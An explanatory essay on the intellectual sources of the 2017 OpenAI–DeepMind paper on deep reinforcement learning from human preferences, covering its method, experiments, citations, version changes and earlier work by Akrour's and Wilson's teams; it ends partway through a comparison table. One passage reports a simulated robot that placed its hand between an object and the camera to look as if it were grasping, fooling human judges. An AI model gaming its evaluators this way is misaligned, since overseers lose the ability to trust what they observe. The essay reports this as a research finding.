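# Intellectual sources of the 2017 OpenAI–DeepMind paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences"

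## What did the 2017 work do?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in June 2017, describes a way to train a program on a task without first writing down what counts as success. A person watches pairs of short video clips of the program at work and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network turns those choices into a running score, and the program practises until its score is high. The paper reports that programs trained this way learned to play Atari video games, move simulated robots and turn backflips. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown of OpenAI wrote it with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

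Researchers now call this kind of training reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They applied it to language models between 2019 and 2022, and since 2023 its best-known products have been ChatGPT and similar assistants.

The paper has two versions. The longer one (the arXiv version) was first posted on the preprint server arXiv on 12 June 2017 and was revised as late as February 2023. The shorter one (the proceedings version) appeared in the NIPS 2017 conference proceedings. Both describe the same method and experiments, but some of the explanations differ.

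### Goals that are easier to judge than to write down

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the program, or agent, receives an observation of its surroundings, such as the last few frames of a game, and sends back an action, such as a push of the joystick. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Normally a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent observes and does. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of those numbers over time, usually counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

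By 2017, deep reinforcement learning worked well when a good reward function was available. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Mnih, Badia and colleagues used game points as the reward and trained agents whose median score over 57 Atari games was above a human player's. The synchronous version of their algorithm is called A2C. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), John Schulman and colleagues introduced TRPO, an algorithm that learned from scratch to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

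The reward formulas behind those successes were short. Schulman's swimmer was rewarded for its forward speed, minus a tiny penalty for effort. But many tasks have no such formula. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function. A rough approximation is risky because an agent that maximises a slightly wrong reward may score very well while behaving in ways the person who wrote it did not want.

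It is easier to recognize a good backflip than to write a reward function for one. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI post that accompanied the paper, describes how Amodei, Christiano and their colleague Alex Ray spent two hours writing a reward by hand for a one-legged simulated robot. Their formula multiplies the speed of the backward roll by a factor that depends on height, joint motion and backward sliding. The robot trained with it did flip, but less elegantly than the one that learned from human choices.

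A person cannot easily demonstrate a task for a robot that has many joints and a body unlike a human's. A person also cannot reward an agent by hand throughout its training. The Atari agents in the 2017 paper trained for 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play for each game at fifteen steps a second. But a person can answer a few thousand quick questions, if something else supplies the rest of the feedback.

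### How the method works

The agent begins by acting more or less at random. Software cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds (25 steps in the Atari games, 15 to 60 in the robot tasks) and shows them to a person two at a time. The person can prefer the left clip or the right one, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The software records a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards a "can't tell".

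A second neural network, separate from the policy, learns from these answers. This is the reward model; Christiano and colleagues also call it the reward predictor. It takes an observation and an action and returns a number (in the Atari games it takes the last four frames instead). Nobody tells it what the number should be. The only requirement is that the numbers, added up over each clip, should account for the choices people made. If $\hat r$ is the reward model and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

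$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$ of a clip.

If the model's rewards add up to 2 over the first clip and 1 over the second, the formula gives $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73 per cent, for the first clip. Sums of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference counts, just as Elo ratings in chess estimate who will win from the gap between two players' points. The choices therefore don't determine the reward's zero point, so the software rescales the model's output to a fixed average and spread before passing it to the agent.

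Fitting the model means choosing $\hat r$ to make the following loss small:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{D}\ \sum_{i=1}^{2} \mu(i)\,\log p_i$$

Here $D$ is the database of answers, $p_1$ is the probability that the formula above gives to the first clip of a pair, $p_2=1-p_1$ is the probability left for the second, and $\mu$ records each answer. If the person chose the first clip, $\mu(1)=1$ and $\mu(2)=0$, and for a tie both are one half. In the example, choosing the first clip adds about 0.31 to the loss, and choosing the second adds about 1.31. The larger loss pushes the model to narrow the gap between the two sums or reverse it.

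People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is clearly better. The formula alone doesn't account for this, because the chance it gives of a "wrong" answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between the clips grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This changes the 73 per cent to 0.9 × 73 + 0.1 × 50, or about 71 per cent. The effect is larger for lopsided pairs. If the sums differ by 10 and the person presses the wrong key, the loss from that answer is about 10 without the allowance and about 3 with it.

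Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models at once, each on its own random resample of the human answers, and averaged the results. They also used the three models to choose which pairs to show people. For every pair shown, all three models predicted the answer to about ten candidate pairs, and the pairs on which the predictions varied most were kept. The aim was to use people's time on the pairs whose answers were hardest to predict. Christiano and colleagues call this selection method a crude approximation and found that it hurt performance on some tasks.

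Meanwhile, the agent treats the model's output as an ordinary reward and maximises it, using A2C in the Atari games and TRPO in the robot tasks. The reward changes as new answers arrive, and the authors chose these two algorithms partly because policy gradient methods like them had coped with changing rewards before. They also raised the incentive to explore in TRPO to help the agent adapt to these changes.

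The agent acts while the system asks for comparisons between clips of its behaviour and fits the reward model to the answers. As the agent improves, it produces new clips, and the answers about them correct the model in the situations the agent has now reached. The system asks questions often at first and less often later. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons concern the random behaviour of an untrained agent.

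### What the experiments found

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" mostly reports experiments on tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to grade the result. To keep the agent from picking up the goal in other ways, they covered the score display in the Atari games and removed the signal that an episode had ended. If episodes stopped when a robot fell over, for example, that signal could teach the agent something about falling.

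The judges were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of clips, and spent between half an hour and five hours on a task. Their instructions told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and then explained what "better" meant. For the hopping robot, it meant movement to the right, with height as a tie-breaker. Before judging a game, they had to play it for five minutes. Since the goals were already spelled out, these tests show that an algorithm can learn a goal from a person's choices well enough to use it, but not that people can convey a goal nobody could state. For comparison, the researchers ran the same method with a synthetic judge, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward itself.

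On eight MuJoCo robot tasks, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with 700 comparisons, though training was less steady. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to success, and so guides the agent earlier. In the proceedings version, they add that differences in reward scale may also be responsible. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged "Ant", where they were clearly better, apparently because people had been told to prefer an upright robot.

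The seven Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 comparisons from the synthetic judge were enough to match or nearly match ordinary training. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained with the synthetic judge improved a good deal but never reached that level. Agents trained on human answers did about as well as those trained on synthetic ones, or slightly worse. In the driving game Enduro, they did better than agents trained with A3C, the asynchronous algorithm on which A2C is based. An agent exploring at random rarely manages to overtake another car in Enduro, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards doing so.

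The agent clearly failed at Qbert when trained on human answers, never getting past the first level. With the synthetic judge, it eventually did nearly as well as with ordinary training, so the problem seems to lie less in learning from comparisons than in what a person can make out from a second or two of the game. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) gave a harsher account for DeepMind than the paper did, writing in *Learning through human feedback* that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout.

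All these results from human feedback deserve some caution. Each curve shows a single run, and reinforcement learning can vary a lot from run to run. The curves for synthetic feedback and ordinary reinforcement learning average three or five runs. On two of the eight robot tasks, one of the authors acted as the judge because time was short.

Agents also learned behaviours for which no reward existed. The one-legged robot learned to do backflips in sequence, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour of human time, while the agent built up about 70 hours of simulated experience. A two-legged running robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from roughly 1,300 to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes of background confused it. The method is meant for cases like these, but the evidence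 for them is weaker because it consists of videos, with no score to check them against. The authors also made the comparisons themselves. Leike and colleagues mention the backflip together with feedback from non-experts, a connection the paper does not support.

A system that learns from what a person sees can learn behavior that only looks right. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed that case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges gauge depth.

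The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, always using synthetic answers, to find out what each part contributed. Three of these tests matter most for tracing the method's origins.

When people gave all their feedback at the start of training, the agent could learn bizarre behaviour. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. As the agent's behaviour changed, it reached situations that the feedback did not cover, where the reward model could predict far too much reward. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training.

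Comparing single frames instead of clips was tested only on the robot tasks, where it did much worse for the same number of comparisons. Longer clips give the model more information per comparison but less per frame. Very short clips save little time, because a person still needs a moment to understand the scene. The paper therefore used the shortest clips for which judging time had begun to increase with clip length.

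They also tried replacing comparisons with scores, fitting the model to the true total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much there. Neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. Their main reason for using comparisons, however, was that they found people more consistent when comparing than when scoring. The test did not measure this, since the scores came from the simulator rather than from people.

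Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human answers for an Atari game cost about 36 dollars in labour at the American minimum wage, comparable to the computing cost of about 25 dollars.

### The parts of the work

The 2017 paper joins several ideas that need not have come from the same place:

- the motive, which is to give an agent a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down, and to do so partly for the sake of safety;
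- learning a reward function from human judgements and then maximising it, where a simpler design would use the judgements directly as rewards;
- asking people to compare short clips, as opposed to scoring them, or comparing single moments or whole performances;
- the choice formula, which converts differences in summed reward into probabilities;
- choosing questions by the disagreement among several reward models;
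- collecting feedback throughout training;
- doing all of this with deep neural networks, on tasks that take hundreds of hours of experience.

An earlier work may account for only one of these. For instance, the comparisons could have come from a paper on robot control, and the reason for using them from an essay on AI safety.

### What can show that an idea was a source

The best evidence of influence is a statement by authors that they followed someone's approach. But researchers often write the survey of related work after they finish the method, and "follows" can then mean little more than "resembles". A citation alone is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the authors knew of a work by the time they published, not that they knew of it when they designed the method. Many citations only credit a tool, such as a simulator.

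An author's own account, in an interview or a later essay, can supply details that a scientific paper leaves out, such as why the project began, who proposed what, and which idea came first. People tidy such stories as they remember them and have a stake in how they are told, so an account from the time is more reliable than one from years later. Something an author wrote before the project is valuable because it is dated and unaffected by hindsight. It shows that the author already had the idea, but not whether the idea shaped the joint work or where the author had found it.

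The 2017 acknowledgements thank Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who co-wrote a 2016 paper on learning rewards from scores, for reading drafts. They were therefore in touch with the team and had an opportunity to influence the work, but reading a draft that already existed doesn't show that the method came from them.

Similarity on its own is weak evidence that one paper influenced another. The choice formula goes back to a 1952 statistics paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and anyone who wants to turn comparisons into scores is likely to come across it, so two papers can share it without any direct connection. People working on the same problem can also reach the same solution independently. If human time is scarce, for example, more than one person will think of asking about the cases where the model is least sure.

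Historians of ideas have a strict test for influence. The later author must have known the earlier work, could not have found the idea anywhere else, and could not have arrived at it alone. Hardly any claim of influence passes. Hyrkkänen argues in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a critique of explaining ideas by influences, that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. For a paper with six authors and a long list of references, it is more realistic to grade the strength of each link. A link is firmer when several kinds of evidence agree, and weaker when it rests on similarity and a plausible date. Dates are better at ruling out a link than at confirming one. An idea that first appeared after June 2017 cannot have influenced the work, and one that appeared only a few months earlier needs some evidence that the authors had encountered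 it in time.

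## Which earlier works does the paper name?

The arXiv version lists 45 references, most of which reveal little about where the method came from. Christiano and colleagues cite some only as tools and others just once, in a long string of citations. One such string includes Picbreeder, a website where people worked together to breed pictures, and an experiment in breeding Super Mario players. About fifteen references concern a particular part of the work, and for those the exact wording matters. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge an influence when they write that they follow some earlier researchers, but not when they write that one of their steps is "similar to" another team's or that their work "could also be seen" as a case of a more general theory.

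### Works the authors say they followed

In their broadest acknowledgement, Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach as" two papers on agents that learn from a person's comparisons, *APRIL* (2012) and *Programming by Feedback* (2014). Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag wrote both, the second with Jean-Christophe Souplet. The sentence is the same in both versions of the 2017 paper, and the differences follow immediately. Akrour's team worked on small problems with hand-chosen features, and asked people to compare whole performances instead of clips.

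Christiano and colleagues also estimate how much human time they saved by having people compare clips instead of whole performances. In the arXiv version, they estimate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's team in less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth of the time. In the proceedings version, they state directly that comparing whole performances would take about ten times as much human time per answer.

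*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* names a different source for its way of questioning people, saying that its approach "closely follows" *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. In defining the problem, it also calls its clip comparisons "very similar to" Wilson's queries, except that it does not assume the system can be reset to any chosen state. The two clips therefore usually begin in different situations, which makes a person's choice harder to interpret.

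The arXiv version of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" names Wilson's paper six times, more often than any other work. Several of those mentions are critical. Wilson's team tested their method only on simulated answers, and Christiano and colleagues doubt that it would work on complex tasks or with real people. Still, these mentions are better evidence of influence than a place in a survey of related work, because the paper describes its own queries by comparing them with Wilson's.

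The paper's acknowledgement of earlier work on choosing questions is weaker. It calls its use of disagreement among reward models "similar to" *Active Reward Learning* (2014), by Christian Daniel and colleagues, who worked on robots. It says that ideally one would ask the question whose answer is expected to be most valuable, and for that idea it cites Akrour's 2012 paper and *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a workshop paper by David Krueger, Jan Leike, Owain Evans and John Salvatier about agents that are penalized for observing their rewards. Leike, one of the 2017 paper's six authors, had therefore worked on rationing feedback the year before.

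The authors also use "follows" for the choice formula, which they credit to Bradley and Terry and describe as a special case of a rule from the psychologists R. Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. The word doesn't show that the project began with a reading of 1950s statistics, or that the team started from Akrour's papers. But learning a reward from comparisons was not new in 2017, and the authors don't claim it was. In the introduction they say that others had already considered the basic approach, and they describe their main contribution as scaling it up to deep reinforcement learning.

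The paper cites *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, to justify using policy gradient methods, which had already succeeded with changing rewards. Ho and Ermon's work is about learning from demonstrations, so research outside the literature on preferences had a minor influence on the choice of training algorithm.

### Works named as contrasts or relatives

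"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites some of the work that looks closest to it mainly to explain how its own approach differs. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed from 2009, also fits a reward function to a person's feedback. In the arXiv version, Christiano and colleagues object that TAMER deals with much simpler settings, where an agent can learn good behaviour fairly quickly. They say the other experiments with live trainers cited in the same section are less similar to theirs in method, including work by Patrick Pilarski and colleagues (2011) on a prosthetic arm and by James MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) on feedback that depends on the agent's current policy. In both, the agent learns only while a person is giving feedback, which would be infeasible for an Atari game.

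The paper cites *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, and the paper sets it aside because people cannot demonstrate every task. The arXiv version first describes the approach's two steps, extracting a reward function and then training an agent on it. The paper's own method follows the same steps but uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. This similarity is harder to see in the proceedings version, which says only that such methods "copy the demonstrated behavior".

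The arXiv version gives cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) a short paragraph of its own. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan introduced CIRL in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a game in which a human and a robot share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* says its work "could also be seen [as] a specific instance of" this framework. In its version of the game, the human can act only by stating preferences.

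Right or wrong, that classification is weak evidence of the method's origins, because the authors could have placed a finished method within CIRL without having used CIRL to design it. They say that they follow Akrour and Wilson, but do not say that they follow Hadfield-Menell. They do not mention CIRL again when they explain the reward model, the questions or the training.

### Works named for the motive

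Only in its introduction does the paper cite works on why the problem matters beyond robots and games. Christiano and colleagues connect the danger of a reward that only approximates the intended behavior with "recent concerns about misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems" and cite three works: the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Russell's *Scientific American* article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané.

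Amodei and Christiano thus cite their own paper from the year before. They cite it again when they report that an agent trained on early feedback alone can behave bizarrely, which is the only place where they connect an experimental result with a work on safety. The proceedings version keeps both citations and the sentence about misalignment. The citations don't prove that the team began the work because of safety, since authors often choose a motive for the introduction that will interest readers. But Amodei and Christiano had already published the concerns named here, so the stated motive is probably sincere.

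The table sets the parts of the work against the sources the authors name for them.

| Part of the work | Earlier work named | The authors' wording | In the proceedings version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Bostrom; Russell; Amodei and colleagues | "recent concerns" | Kept |
| Learning a reward function from judgements, then maximising it | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 and 2014 | "follows the same basic approach" | Kept, with less detail |
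| Comparing short clips | Wilson and colleagues | "closely follows", "very similar" | Kept, with less detail |
| Choice formula | Bradley and Terry; Luce; Shepard | "follows", "specialization" | Kept, without the comparison to Elo ratings |
| Choosing questions by disagreement | Daniel and colleagues | "similar to" | Kept |
| Feedback throughout training | None for the design; Amodei and colleagues for the failure without it | "bizarre behavior" | Kept |
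| Deep networks and long training | Mnih and colleagues; Schulman and colleagues; Ho and Ermon | "our key contribution" is the scaling up | Kept |
| The work as a whole | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | "specific instance" | Cut |

The table lists no separate source for continuous feedback, but the idea may not have been new in 2017, as the authors may have counted it as part of the "basic approach" they took from Akrour. The use of short clips owes less to earlier work than the table suggests, because the authors chose the clip length based on their own measurements of how long people took to judge.

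### What changed between the two versions

The proceedings version of the paper by Christiano and colleagues does not mention CIRL or Hadfield-Menell. The bibliographic database dblp lists the paper at pages 4299 to 4307, and the published file of those nine pages breaks off in the middle of the acknowledgements, with no reference list. Since the text mentions neither CIRL nor Hadfield-Menell, a reference list would have had no reason to include them.

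The authors might have changed their minds about the connection, but they were also shortening a longer text, which runs on to an eleventh page in the arXiv version. They cut the discussion of MacGlashan's work, the comparison with chess ratings, the diagram of the method, the numbered list of aims and the estimate of what the human answers cost. Cutting a diagram doesn't suggest second thoughts. The section on related work shrank by well over a third, and a paragraph that explained no part of the algorithm was an obvious thing to drop.

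The works they kept show their priorities more clearly. With less room, they still named Akrour for the approach and Wilson for the questions. They even made the contrast with TAMER more specific, adding that it learns from ratings and that the person has to watch the agent as it acts. If CIRL had supplied the design, it would have been odd to cut it and keep these. But CIRL could have influenced how they thought about the problem even if a description of the algorithm didn't need it.

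The conference's reviewers did not prompt the cut. NIPS published three unsigned reviews of the paper by Christiano and colleagues, and none mentions CIRL. Two reviewers thought the method too close to earlier work on learning from preferences. One called it a trivial extension of existing methods, and the other found the contribution "rather incremental" and pointed to a 2016 paper by Christian Wirth and colleagues. Both were judging resemblance and had no special knowledge of how the project began, but their judgements match the authors' own account of which literature the method belonged to.

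The CIRL paragraph appears in the fourth arXiv version, dated 17 February 2023, more than five years after the conference. If the authors had added it only then, it would be weak evidence of what they were thinking in 2017.

Several details make that unlikely. The proceedings version contains changes that look like answers to the reviews:

- The first reviewer asked whether the compared clips started from different states, and the authors added a note that they almost never start from the same one.
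- The third reviewer was not satisfied with the explanation of why synthetic answers sometimes beat the true reward, and the authors added two other possible causes.
- The same reviewer had brought up Wirth's work, and the authors cited Wirth a second time.

None of these changes is in the 2023 text. It also contains a confusing sentence about the robot tasks, which says that the rewards are linear functions but also that they are all quadratic. The authors had corrected this sentence for the conference. The newest works in the 2023 text's reference list date from the spring of 2017. Despite its date, the 2023 text is therefore mostly an older draft than the proceedings version.

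The authors most plausibly wrote the CIRL paragraph in 2017 and cut it when they shortened the paper. Someone could have added it to the draft later, but a person adding a connection with CIRL in 2023 would have had six years of newer work to mention, and the paragraph cites only the original CIRL paper. The 2023 revision may have done little more than repair links, since the videos are behind shortened web addresses in the proceedings version and in a shared folder in the 2023 text. If so, the paragraph is evidence that the authors knew of CIRL and saw a connection by the time they wrote up the work, though the wording doesn't show how much earlier they saw it.

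### Christiano's missing posts

Before 2017, Christiano wrote online posts about what he called approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the action it expects to be rated highest by its overseer, the person whose judgements define the goal. The reference list doesn't include these posts or anyone else's blog posts. It consists mainly of conference and journal papers, with seven preprints, a few books, a doctoral thesis and Russell's magazine article.

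This fits the habits of machine learning researchers at the time, who freely cited unreviewed preprints but seldom cited blog posts, even ones their colleagues had read and debated. An author also has less reason to credit his own earlier thinking than someone else's, particularly in a paper with five co-authors. The posts would therefore probably be missing from the list whether or not they had shaped the project, so their absence is weak evidence either way.

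Habit is only a partial explanation, though, because the authors cited a popular article and a book of philosophy to explain why the problem mattered. They could have cited a post in the same sentence, but they cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research paper Christiano had co-written. Some of his earlier thinking may have come in through that reference.

Christiano and colleagues call the person who compares clips a "human overseer", the term used for the person in charge of an approval-directed agent. This is weak evidence that the posts influenced the paper, since the word is ordinary enough that another author could have chosen it. Finding out whether they mattered requires comparing their content with the method and looking at what the paper's authors said elsewhere.

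### The people who read drafts

The acknowledgements name nine readers, three of whom had co-written works in the reference list. Pietquin and Piot co-wrote *Score-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and a 2017 preprint about using demonstrations to start an agent's training. Owain Evans wrote the paper on observing rewards at a cost with Krueger, Leike and Salvatier.

The contact with Pietquin and Piot is suggestive because the 2017 authors tested comparisons against scores, and readers with that background might well have asked how the two compared. There is no record that they did, and the authors had their own reason to run the test. The direction of influence is even less certain with Evans. He and Leike were already collaborators, so an idea about when to ask for feedback could have come from either of them or from their joint work.

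The paper thanks nobody from Akrour's, Wilson's or Daniel's teams for reading a draft, though it names their work as its main technical source. This suggests that their ideas reached the 2017 team through publications. The four researchers who wrote the CIRL paper are missing from the acknowledgements too, but the 2017 team knew their research well. Abbeel co-wrote five works in the reference list, including the one that introduced TRPO, and Russell wrote or co-wrote three. An absence from the acknowledgements therefore does not rule out contact.

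### The announcement

OpenAI published its announcement on 13 June 2017, the day after the preprint appeared. It says that machine learning systems with human feedback "have been explored before". Each of those four words is a separate link, but the sentence names no researchers. The post doesn't mention CIRL or approval-directed agents, and it says the method can complement reinforcement learning and imitation learning.

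The announcement gives safety much more prominence than the paper does. It opens by presenting the removal of hand-written goals as a step towards safe AI, and says the work was a collaboration with DeepMind's safety team. It is a better source for how the researchers wanted the public to understand the project than for how they designed the algorithm. Its date gives it some value, because the researchers led with the safety motive before anyone could know that the method would later be used to train chatbots.

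## How much of the method existed already?

Researchers had been training agents from rankings or comparisons instead of numerical rewards for about six years before the 2017 paper, in a field they call preference-based reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues say they followed two teams, each of which had worked out roughly half of the 2017 method. Riad Akrour's team, near Paris, fitted a score to an expert's preferences and then searched for behaviour that scored well, but the expert had to judge whole performances. Aaron Wilson's team, at Oregon State University, asked for comparisons of short clips but did not learn a reward function from the answers.

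### Learning a score from whole performances

Akrour's work began with swarm robotics, in which many small robots do a job together. A person may know what the swarm should achieve without knowing what each robot should do, in which case they can't write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate its part. Simulators help less than usual, because the computation required grows faster than the number of robots, and real robots differ slightly from one another. But an expert can still watch two behaviours and say which is better.

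Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), turned this ability into a loop of four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy for a fixed time.
2. The expert ranks the performance against earlier ones.
3. A program refits a score to all the rankings so far.
4. The program searches for a policy with a higher score, which the robot demonstrates next.

To compute the score, the program sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and records what fraction of its time the robot spent in each. If $\mu_i$ is the fraction for cluster $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight the program has learned for that cluster, the score is

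$$J(\mu)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i$$

A robot that spends 80 per cent of its time in a cluster with weight 2 and the rest in one with weight −1 scores 1.4. This is the same as giving the robot a reward at every moment and taking the average. Akrour's score has much the same structure as the 2017 reward model, except that it uses a list of weights instead of a neural network. Akrour and colleagues noticed that the weights put a value on individual states, but added that these values are relative to the policies the expert has seen so far. A state that looks good early in training can therefore lose its value later.

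The fitting is similar too, because both methods penalize each pair based only on the gap between its two totals. The program searches for small weights that put each preferred performance at least one point ahead of its rival, and the penalty for a pair that falls short is the size of the shortfall. The penalty is therefore 0 if the preferred performance is one point ahead and 2 if it is one point behind. In the 2017 loss, the same two cases give about 0.31 and 1.31.

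The policy was already a neural network in 2011, with only 121 weights. An evolutionary search made random changes to the network, ran each variant and kept the one with the highest total of its score and a bonus for behaving unlike the policies the expert had seen. Akrour's team also tried to learn the score directly from the network's weights, but that version learned very little because a small change in the weights can completely change what a robot does.

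In the main test, a simulated robot had to cross a maze with infrared sensors that reached only six centimetres, so all places far from a wall looked the same. It reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average. It needed 140 when the evolutionary search relied on the expert, instead of the learned score, to judge every variant. In a second test, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the learned score cut the number of demonstrations about tenfold. On a small grid, however, a search for new behaviour found the best policy after about 20 demonstrations, compared with 30 using the learned score. The "expert" in these tests was a rule rather than a person. It ranked one robot above another if, for example, it came closer to the goal or reached it sooner.

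### Choosing what to show the expert

The next paper asked less of the expert and chose its questions more carefully. In the system of Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, the expert says only whether each new performance is better than the best one so far. Many different sets of weights will agree with a handful of such answers. The program considers all of them and looks for a performance $u$ that makes the following average large:

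$$\text{EUS}(u)=\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max\big(\langle w,u\rangle,\ \langle w,u^*\rangle\big)\Big]$$

Here $u^*$ is the best performance so far, $\langle w,u\rangle$ is the score of $u$ under the weights $w$, and the average runs over every $w$ that fits the answers. EUS stands for expected utility of selection, a criterion Akrour's team took from research on recommendation systems.

Suppose the best performance so far is worth 5 points. One new candidate is certain to be worth 6, and another is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. The second candidate is worth only 5 on average, but if it turns out badly, the expert will keep the old performance. The expected value after the comparison is therefore half of 10 plus half of 5, or 7.5, so the program shows the second candidate. The formula gives uncertain candidates a higher score when the expert's answer will reveal how good they are.

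Averaging over all the possible weights takes too much computing, so APRIL fits the weights just twice, once assuming the expert prefers the new performance and once assuming the expert prefers the old one. It then combines the two results according to a rough estimate of how likely each answer is. On artificial problems this shortcut worked well with 10 weights, but it did less well as the number rose to 100, and its advantage over choosing at random shrank.

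Akrour's team tested the whole system on two problems, again with a fixed rule standing in for the expert. In one, the agent sets monthly drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, and the better treatment leaves the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity after a year. In the other, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. APRIL needed about 15 comparisons on each problem to match inverse reinforcement learning, which needed two rounds for the cancer problem and seven for the car. But inverse reinforcement learning started with a complete expert demonstration, while APRIL received only one yes-or-no answer at a time.

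Christiano and colleagues call this way of choosing questions ideal, but it would have taken them a lot of computing time. APRIL searches for a new policy before each question, and training a single policy with deep reinforcement learning takes hours or days.

### Allowing for a mistaken user

People make mistakes, particularly when two performances are nearly equal. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, built this into the fitting. Let $z$ be the true gap in value between two performances. If $z$ is larger than some threshold $\delta$, the user always picks the better one. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct answer falls steadily to one half as the gap closes. The program doesn't know the threshold, so it treats every value from 0 to a maximum $M$ as equally likely. For gaps no larger than $M$, the probability that the user prefers the first performance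 is then

$$P=\frac12+\frac{z}{2M}\left(1+\log\frac{M}{|z|}\right)$$

With $M=1$, the chance that the better performance is preferred is about 67 per cent for a gap of 0.1, 92 per cent for a gap of 0.5, and 100 per cent for a gap of 1.

In the 2014 model, one careless answer about a gap larger than $M$ would permanently rule out the user's true preferences. Three years later, Christiano and colleagues made nearly the opposite assumption. They allowed for random answers, so the chance of a mistake never falls below 5 per cent. This suits contractors who answer hundreds of questions in a row.

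*Programming by Feedback* also mentions the Luce–Shepard rule, the general form of the 2017 formula for turning scores into choices, as one of two usual ways to model a person's answers. Akrour's team preferred their own model because its parameter $M$ is easier to interpret. So the formula was standard in this field by 2014, and the 2017 team didn't need to find it in the older psychology.

In the experiments, the simulated user unexpectedly made more mistakes when the program underestimated his competence. A program that does this learns slowly, so it keeps showing poor performances that are hard to tell apart, and the user gets more of them wrong. When the program rates a competent user highly, it improves quickly and its questions soon become easier.

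The program again needed very few judgements. It took about 30 to learn a grid of 25 squares, two to balance a pole on a moving cart and 15 to keep a simulated bicycle upright. A real humanoid robot, the Nao, learned to reach a target position, such as a raised hand, after 10 comparisons when the problem had 13 states and after 24 when it had 20. Simulated users made the judgements for the grid and the cart.

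Early work already planned to use human judges. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag described training by direct interaction with a human expert and tried their approach in simulation and on a small robot called the e-puck. Their *Interactive Robot Education*, from the same year, dealt with answers that are wrong because the expert made a mistake or lost interest.

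The 2014 paper comes closest to the 2017 paper's two-step design. On the grid and the cart, Akrour and colleagues first learned what the user valued and then gave the result to an established reinforcement learning algorithm. On the bicycle, which had only four state variables, the algorithm could not produce a decent rider from the learned values, and the team went back to an evolutionary search. They thought the algorithm failed because it keeps its average error small, while good riding depends on avoiding large errors anywhere. Maximising a learned reward was thus a known idea in 2014, but it did not yet work reliably.

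The table compares this loop with the later one.

| Step | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 and 2014 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
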